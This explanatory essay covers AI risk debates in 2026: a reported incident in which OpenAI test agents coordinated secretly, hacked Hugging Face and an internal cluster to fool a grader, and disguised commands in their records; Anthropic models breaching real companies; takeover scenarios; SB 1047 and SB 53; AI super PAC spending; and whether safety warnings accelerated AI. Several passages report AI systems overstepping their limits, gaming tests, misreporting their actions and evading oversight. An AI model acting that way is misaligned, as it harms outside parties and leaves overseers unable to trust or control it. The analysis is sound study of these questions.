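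OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July, agents stuck on tasks that were accidentally impossible found a way to leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

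Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program marking the test worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were trying to steal answers, but they had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed that the program would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

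The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their assignment. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Other agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

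About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained disguised commands, so the record showed one action when the agent had carried out another. The disguises they found were small tests meant to deceive the marking program rather than people, but investigators relied on the same records.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was under way. Many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert led staff to investigate on 19 July.

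The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their conclusions.

### The breaches at Anthropic

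OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems in six of those runs. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the models had internet access although they had been told they had none, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

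The three models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company. It carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026.
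- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and setup around a model. It also found the newest model's restraint encouraging, but warned against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. The company has an interest in that verdict, though its account partly supports it, since false instructions misled the models. The verdict fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after recognizing the mistake.

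Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Rogue agents or an open door

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick argued that the episode was an ordinary security failure. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) says that OpenAI lowered its safeguards, built its containment badly and then described the result as proof of its models' power. "They escaped because someone left the door open," Klonick wrote. She also quoted the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

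Some people went further and dismissed the incident as marketing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls that ridiculous, because OpenAI had failed to notice for days that its models were attacking a partner. Klonick doesn't think the company staged the attack either, but she argues that fear of a machine too powerful to contain leads legislators to the wrong remedies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved one agent altering a test. By that standard, she felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could next hide a lasting operation of their own inside an AI company, then weaken the company's monitoring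 and draw newer models into the group. As staff handed over more work, the agents might come to control the company, and with it the AI systems that governments and armies depend on.

Only the beginning of that sequence resembles anything that has happened. Calling it halfway assumes that the remaining steps are known and no harder than those already taken. Cotra herself writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. One reader suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were trying too hard to complete a task. Scott Alexander answers this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He concedes that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, but argues that following instructions in a way nobody wanted is what misalignment looks like.

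Several findings favour one reading over the other.

| Finding | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. | Early loss of control, because clearer instructions might not have stopped them |
| Complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. | Early loss of control, because part of the fault lay in the model |
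| Agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. | Early loss of control, because separate tests no longer kept them apart |
| OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious this was. | Ordinary failure |
| Agents tried to deceive a marking program and showed little interest in deceiving people. | Ordinary failure, because nothing suggests a plan to escape human control |
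| Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. | Ordinary failure |

Klonick wrote before the detailed reports came out. They weaken her image of an open door, because OpenAI's agents got out by combining several previously unknown security flaws. But OpenAI also admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, which supports her view of the company.

These interpretations conflict less than their proponents suggest. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, while their training better explains why hundreds of them took the opportunity. People could still stop the agents in July once they knew about them, but the people in charge did not know for eleven days. Anthropic's breaches are much closer to ordinary accidents.

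Klonick recommends mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards and liability for harm to outsiders. These rules would apply inside the laboratory, before release, and she notes that most existing and proposed AI laws do not apply there. Someone who shares Cotra's fears would also want these rules but would doubt that they were enough.

### AI that speeds up AI research

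Cotra's scenario becomes more plausible if companies hand their research to AI and progress accelerates as a result. Amodei thinks this has begun, while Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck. Anthropic has given its models a growing share of its research, but the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of that work.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose AI did a fraction p of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and in practice more, because AI also takes time and people have to check what it does. But raising AI's share from 80% to 90% would take the pace from five times the original to ten times. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones as AI took over the last human tasks, unless some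 of those tasks proved impossible to hand over or the supply of computing power set the limit.

Anthropic's finding therefore counts against the claim that runaway improvement is already under way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether it will happen later. The finding is also compatible with a smaller acceleration, of perhaps a third or a half, and it relies on the company's measurement of itself.

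The Hugging Face attack was an accidental trial of AI research without people. The agents ran projects over several days, divided the work and built shared tools. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have. Yet the agents duplicated and disrupted one another's work, and they spent most of their effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist. A person who knew the test could easily have told them there was no check. This fits Narayanan's view, although better agents might have tested sooner whether the check existed.

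### What would change minds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and whether AI had been shown to seek power in harmful ways. The July attack is only partial evidence of harmful power-seeking, because the agents gathered passwords and administrator rights in order to pass a test. Agents that kept an operation running inside a company after staff had tried to remove it would be clearer evidence. Cotra wrote in late August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, so her forecast could start to look wrong by March 2027. A sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, measured by outsiders, should also trouble anyone who thinks of AI as a normal technology.

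The questions most likely to change the worried participants' minds concerned alignment. They would become less worried if, by 2030, evaluators such as METR had not found AI systems able to replicate on their own and avoid shutdown. Anthropic's newest model offers another test. Researchers could put many models in front of realistic targets under controlled conditions. If newer models reliably stopped, even when they had no reason to suspect a test, that would be evidence that training can instil restraint.

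Some of the most useful evidence could come from further investigation of the July incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants an independent inquiry to establish, including whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour, whether the company's remedies would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover these questions. If a change in training removed the behaviour from later models, the case that it was an ordinary, correctable fault would be much stronger. If the behaviour returned in a well-sealed test with clear limits, poor containment could no longer explain it.

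A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that companies had solved the problem or that agents had become better at altering the records that would reveal it.

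## Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. One way to test this is to look at what AI companies did when a legislature was close to passing AI rules. The best record comes from California's SB 1047, because several of the companies it would have affected put their demands in writing in the summer of 2024.

### What SB 1047 required

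State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it several times. The August version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models (versions trained further on new data) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

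Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have to write a safety and security protocol, setting out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish it with any trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

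Critical harm meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime
- other harms of comparable severity

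The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, and information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $10 million.

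The ban on risky use exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The duties on security and shutdown would still have applied.

### Sponsors and amendments

Three outside groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that the Center for AI Safety also helped draft it. None of these groups sells AI models. But Fortune (2024) reported in July that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, was also an adviser to Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk later backed the bill.

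Bareis and his colleagues consider the bill alarmist and quote a phrase about AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but that phrase comes from the Assembly committee's analysis. The bill's findings are about weapons and cyberattacks. Some of its supporters were not concerned about catastrophe. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, and Hyperdimensional reports that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe.

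The June draft required anyone who sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price list and barred them from setting prices or access in anticompetitive ways. No company hoping to shut out rivals would have wanted these rules. The August version does not include them.

Other changes helped developers more generally. Legislators dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected small companies that adapt large models. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener told reporters that the result was a "reasonable, light-touch bill", though he had not given the industry everything it wanted.

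### What the companies asked for

Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), Dario Amodei wrote that the amended version was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the identity checks on data centres' customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he thought people could abuse.

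Most of these objections would have made the law easier for every developer to comply with, which a company that wanted high barriers would be unlikely to request. But Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and Amodei pointed out that some other companies did not. Anthropic would therefore have had to change less than those companies to comply.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. He supported its focus on safe development but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because weapons are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). He suggested states regulate matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes instead. A law on hiring would apply largely to OpenAI's customers. Amodei also thought federal rules might be best in theory, but he doubted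 Congress would pass any in time.

Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. ThePrint reported that Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote little about whistleblower protection in their letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

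Investors such as a16z and the start-up funder Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Critics in California's business community feared that the threshold would eventually change to cover start-ups, and that the shutdown rule favoured closed models. The Assembly committee replied that the $100 million threshold was fixed, and that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled, so downloaded models would contain no kill switch.

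That reply deals with the switch but not with a larger problem for open models. SB 1047 extended a developer's duty of care to altered copies of its model, which a developer can't control once it has published the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers, so they would largely have avoided this problem. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm the open-source community. This is the most plausible way the bill might have helped established companies, whatever they intended.

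In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, the four professors called the bill the "bare minimum" and said that sandwich shops faced more regulation than dangerous AI systems. They pointed out that the bill required no licence, relied on companies' own assessments of risk and did not make developers automatically liable for a catastrophe.

Most of the leading developers' reactions to SB 1047 suggest that it was not a scheme to protect them. OpenAI opposed the bill, Meta and Google objected to it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm approval only after getting it softened.

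### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by their cost and computation, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

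Taken literally, the first objection is an argument for a law that covers more companies, including smaller ones, which is the opposite of what the industry had asked for. But Newsom also began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. The message doesn't show whether he was persuaded by the companies' letters, by the members of Congress who had asked him to veto the bill, or by his own doubts about thresholds.

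### What survived in SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (August 2024 version) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
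| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Identity checks by data centres | Required | Not required |
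| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The revenue test was added late. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a limit of $100 million, meant to spare start-ups. By September, according to the same committee, developers earning less than $500 million had only to publish a simpler transparency report. The September amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which could matter a good deal for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody.

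Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards a common approach with the federal government. The companies' positions had changed less than the bill had. Wiener had removed the audits, the release ban and the shutdown duty, and what remained was close to what the leading developers had already promised to do.

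### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

Critics who suspect regulatory capture often cite Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. But he also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, and a company trying to shut them out would have had little reason to add that.

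In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to soften the AI Act. The company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have brought strict legal duties.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman proposed a much stricter licensing scheme. The company may have cared most about having one national rule, or it may have been most willing to support regulation when it was unlikely to pass. In either case, OpenAI resisted the rules that were closest to taking effect, and its request to Brussels for fewer duties is hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection from competitors.

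### The two networks of 2026

Letters cost very little, but in 2026 AI investors, executives and companies spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million. In 2023 Andreessen had warned that AI executives would use regulation to shut out competitors, but two years later he and one of those executives were funding the same campaign against state regulation.

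Public First started a few months later to support candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic promised it $20 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First's non-profit arm eventually raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because funding a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

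The election results below come from NDTV Profit, which published them two days or so after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

These sums total about $117 million, but Stan cites an independent tracker that found $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap may come from the networks' spending on other things, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Republican who became governor of Florida.

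Neither network talked much about its own cause at first. The Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future's advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if they never mentioned AI. Leading the Future also helped both parties. At one point in the primaries, its three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

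### The Bores primary

The networks fought their most expensive contest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, who sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was far from leading the race at the time, and the attack gave him useful publicity.

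In March, each side cited a poll as evidence that its spending was working. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's gave him 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

Published totals for the race differ, partly because some date from before the vote. The table includes a total from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

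| Source | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, March | $1.95 million | $602,208 |
| Common Dreams, before the vote | $5.7 million | not given |
| Scripps News, after the vote | over $8 million | not given |
| UA.News, November | $8 million | not given |
| NDTV Profit, November | $8 million | $15 million |
| Stan, November | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million |
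| Sledge, October | $21.3 million for both sides together | |

The figures in the last three rows still differ by nearly $2 million. Sledge used federal election records, and the others may have included spending that he left out.

By every final count, Bores's supporters spent far more than his opponents, but he lost. It is therefore hard to attribute his defeat to Leading the Future's money, though he might have won without the attacks. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not clearly reject regulation. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and in October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

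### Why safe seats prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because candidates in safe seats usually win without help. A group that backed 40 candidates who could not lose and 8 who had an even chance should expect 44 wins out of 48, even if its advertisements didn't change a single vote.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of these, in South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18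 points in 2024.

A seat that is safe in November can still be contested in the primary. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes how Leading the Future put $1.5 million into three reliably Republican districts where its candidates faced challengers. Money might matter there, since few people vote in primaries and many voters have never heard of the candidates. Measuring the effect would require comparing those candidates with similar ones who received no help. Public First's best evidence that its spending matters is probably Valerie Foushee's narrow win in her North Carolina primary, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting her, but nobody knows whether she would have won without it.

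Helping to elect someone also doesn't secure their vote. The new governor of Florida came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and Ben McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal "guardrails". But a network that wants Congress to block regulation needs less from the legislators it supports than one that wants Congress to pass it. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so access to a few reluctant legislators may be very useful.

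### Paying for expertise

Donors can also influence policy by paying the people who advise legislators. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellowships for AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that these fellows would persuade Congress to focus on catastrophic risk and require licences, which would help the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what policies to support.

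If a foundation chooses fellows who already think catastrophe is the main danger, their advice will reflect that view even if the foundation gives them no instructions. But congressional offices accept such fellows because those offices have few technical experts of their own, and companies also help to supply that expertise. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were among the funders of another fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress.

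The same objection followed SB 1047. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and Jaan Tallinn funded some of the bill's supporters. Fortune reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed the supporters with the words "EA just doing EA things". Tallinn had a financial interest as an early investor in Anthropic, but he had funded research on AI risk for years before the company existed. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, David Krueger called it "demonstrably false" that fear of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern was decades old. He accepted that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products.

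### Conduct and motive

Companies have mostly opposed rules that would cost them money and supported rules they could easily follow. OpenAI resisted the high-risk label in Europe and the audits and release ban in California. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken enforcement and then supported laws that resembled its own safety policy.

A company would write such a policy and want its rivals to follow it whether it feared catastrophe or merely wanted them to bear the same costs. Likewise, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not show that it cared only about profit, because Ball and others who had no profit at stake also thought it was a bad bill. The exemptions for start-ups weaken the cruder version of Sacks's charge, but Anthropic loses little by accepting them, since few companies that small compete with it at the frontier.

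A company's motives would be easier to judge if it campaigned for a law that hurt it more than it hurt its rivals. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. This could be such a law, because it would most slow the companies that have handed the most research over to AI. Even then, a company that was ahead might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down.

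## Did the warnings speed up the race?

Andreessen and Sacks suspect that AI companies use fear to win favourable rules. A different charge is that warnings about AI helped create those companies. People who warned about superintelligence told rich and ambitious listeners that it was possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of them set out to build it. If so, the AI safety movement hastened the danger it wanted to prevent.

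### Landau-Taylor's charge

The analyst Ben Landau-Taylor made a full version of this argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), published just after Trump returned to office. He compares the movement to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power stations. He says the result was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign about AI's dangers to help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both agreed this could happen and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh it.

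He thinks the movement is now making the same mistake with governments. If it convinces the United States that AI is the key to humanity's future, he expects the government to develop AI for the military, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years. He expects the same researchers to continue their work under a different employer.

Landau-Taylor also doubts that going slower would help. Nobody can say when superintelligence will arrive, so a delay is as likely to push it into a period of incompetent government as out of one. He thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle it less well in 2035 than in 2025. He does not expect the movement to govern AI better than anyone else. The rationalists' training programmes did not produce the promised superior reasoners, and Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud ended effective altruists' belief that they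 were unusually trustworthy. People in the movement also disagree about policy, since some want to preserve the Western lead over China and others want a treaty with it.

The only plan he finds coherent is Yudkowsky's, which is to halt AI research until people have enhanced human intelligence enough to do it safely. He thinks this would require a century or more of worldwide surveillance. He would rather worried people spent their careers making governments, universities and companies more competent in general.

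He overstates the case when he says that advocates of delay can't explain how it would help. Amodei later gave one explanation, that researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two with present models. The essay also mostly asserts its premise that American institutions are declining. He writes that if he became convinced that superintelligence was close, he would want it *sooner*, before the decay spread. A reader who agrees has no reason to regret that the movement sped up AI development. His charge, though, is that the movement failed by its own standards, and that depends on how much it contributed to the speedup.

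### DeepMind and OpenAI

The movement's help probably mattered most to DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 would pay for research on human-level AI. According to Landau-Taylor, DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute who met one of the company's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn also invested early, before Google bought DeepMind in 2014. This is good evidence that the movement's introductions and money helped start a leading laboratory, though the founders might have found another backer a year or two later.

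The records for OpenAI are better because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If not, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation.

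In June Altman sent Musk a plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman suggested five people to govern the new laboratory, including Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. He had also been preparing a letter on regulation, which he proposed to release only once the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to all of it.

Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders, and that the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 was the more immediate cause. The emails partly support this account. Altman and Musk clearly took the power of AI for granted and talked about its danger, but neither the May message nor the June plan mentions Yudkowsky or the meeting, and Altman's stated motive is Google's lead. That lead worried Musk too. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and The Decoder's *Elon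 Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) concludes that fear of Google's dominance drove him from the outset. In a later email, two other founders recalled his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

Altman later gave Yudkowsky more credit than he gets in the emails. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know whether these claims were true.

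OpenAI's founders also heard the backfire argument early. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, replied that the company could share less as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment.

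The best-documented gift from the movement is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. Musk testified that he gave about $38 million (Lyn, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims*), so the grant was large by the standards of the time, though small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board, which later passed to Helen Toner. She was among the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The grant therefore gave the movement some power over the company, but not enough to make the removal last.

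### The case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025, critics inside the safety movement made a more detailed case against the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They argued that Dario Amodei and his colleagues had acted as moderate accelerationists from the beginning, whatever they intended.

Much of the case concerns work they did before they left. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that this grew out of a safety project. Amodei wanted to train models on human judgements, and for that he needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. When Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 advanced chips, he proposed using all of them at once on GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale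 up gradually, but the company's other leaders backed him.

The critics reject three reasons that people at OpenAI gave for moving fast:

- *Someone else would have done it anyway.* Google had invented the underlying design but did not commit itself to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed its executives. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal.
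- *A company that got ahead could take time to make its models safe before releasing them.* OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and laboratories including DeepMind put more resources into language models as a result.
- *Slow research would create a "hardware overhang".* Chips would go on getting cheaper, so a later developer could suddenly train a far larger model, and society would have less time to adapt. The critics answer that training large models increases the demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to build more of them.

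The answer on inevitability is the most important, because it suggests that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT. The critics guess that it did so by at least a few years, which seems high. By 2020 every large technology company had seen from GPT-3 what larger models could do, and several had teams asking for more computing power. But executives turned those teams down for two years, which counts against the idea that the race would have begun at the same time without OpenAI.

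Anthropic then became a competitor itself. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later, a leaked investor pitch described a planned model that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time and would require $1 billion of spending within 18 months. Some employees have since said that holding back was an early strategy and never a commitment.

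One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He wrote that he lacked the time and energy to respond in more detail, and that his views drew partly on non-public information. The critics' account of Amodei's motives relies mostly on Hao's interviews, but nobody disputes that Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic co-authored the papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale.

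The effective altruism movement also supplied AI companies with staff. Leaders of these companies spoke and recruited at the movement's conferences from 2015, according to Landau-Taylor, and prominent members began to speak against the companies only in 2022. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours was still advertising jobs at Anthropic. A company may find it easier to raise another billion dollars than to find another few dozen people able to train a frontier model.

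### Tallinn's answer

Anthropic's first investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Bankman-Fried later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn has often had to explain to critics why he invests in AI even though he fears it.

He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He believed the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He added that he gives more to AI safety when he is richer. His shares do well if AI progresses quickly, which is also when he thinks his gifts are most needed, so the investment works as a hedge.

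Tallinn's claim that somebody else would have provided the money is convincing for 2021, when OpenAI had already shown investors what large models could do, but much less so for DeepMind a decade earlier. The hedge makes sense only if his later gifts reduce the risk by more than his investment raised it. He concedes that uncertainty about whether his actions help or harm "sucks". He also calls the criticism fair if people should choose as though others like them were making the same choice. If every worried investor assumes that somebody else would invest anyway, they all end up investing.

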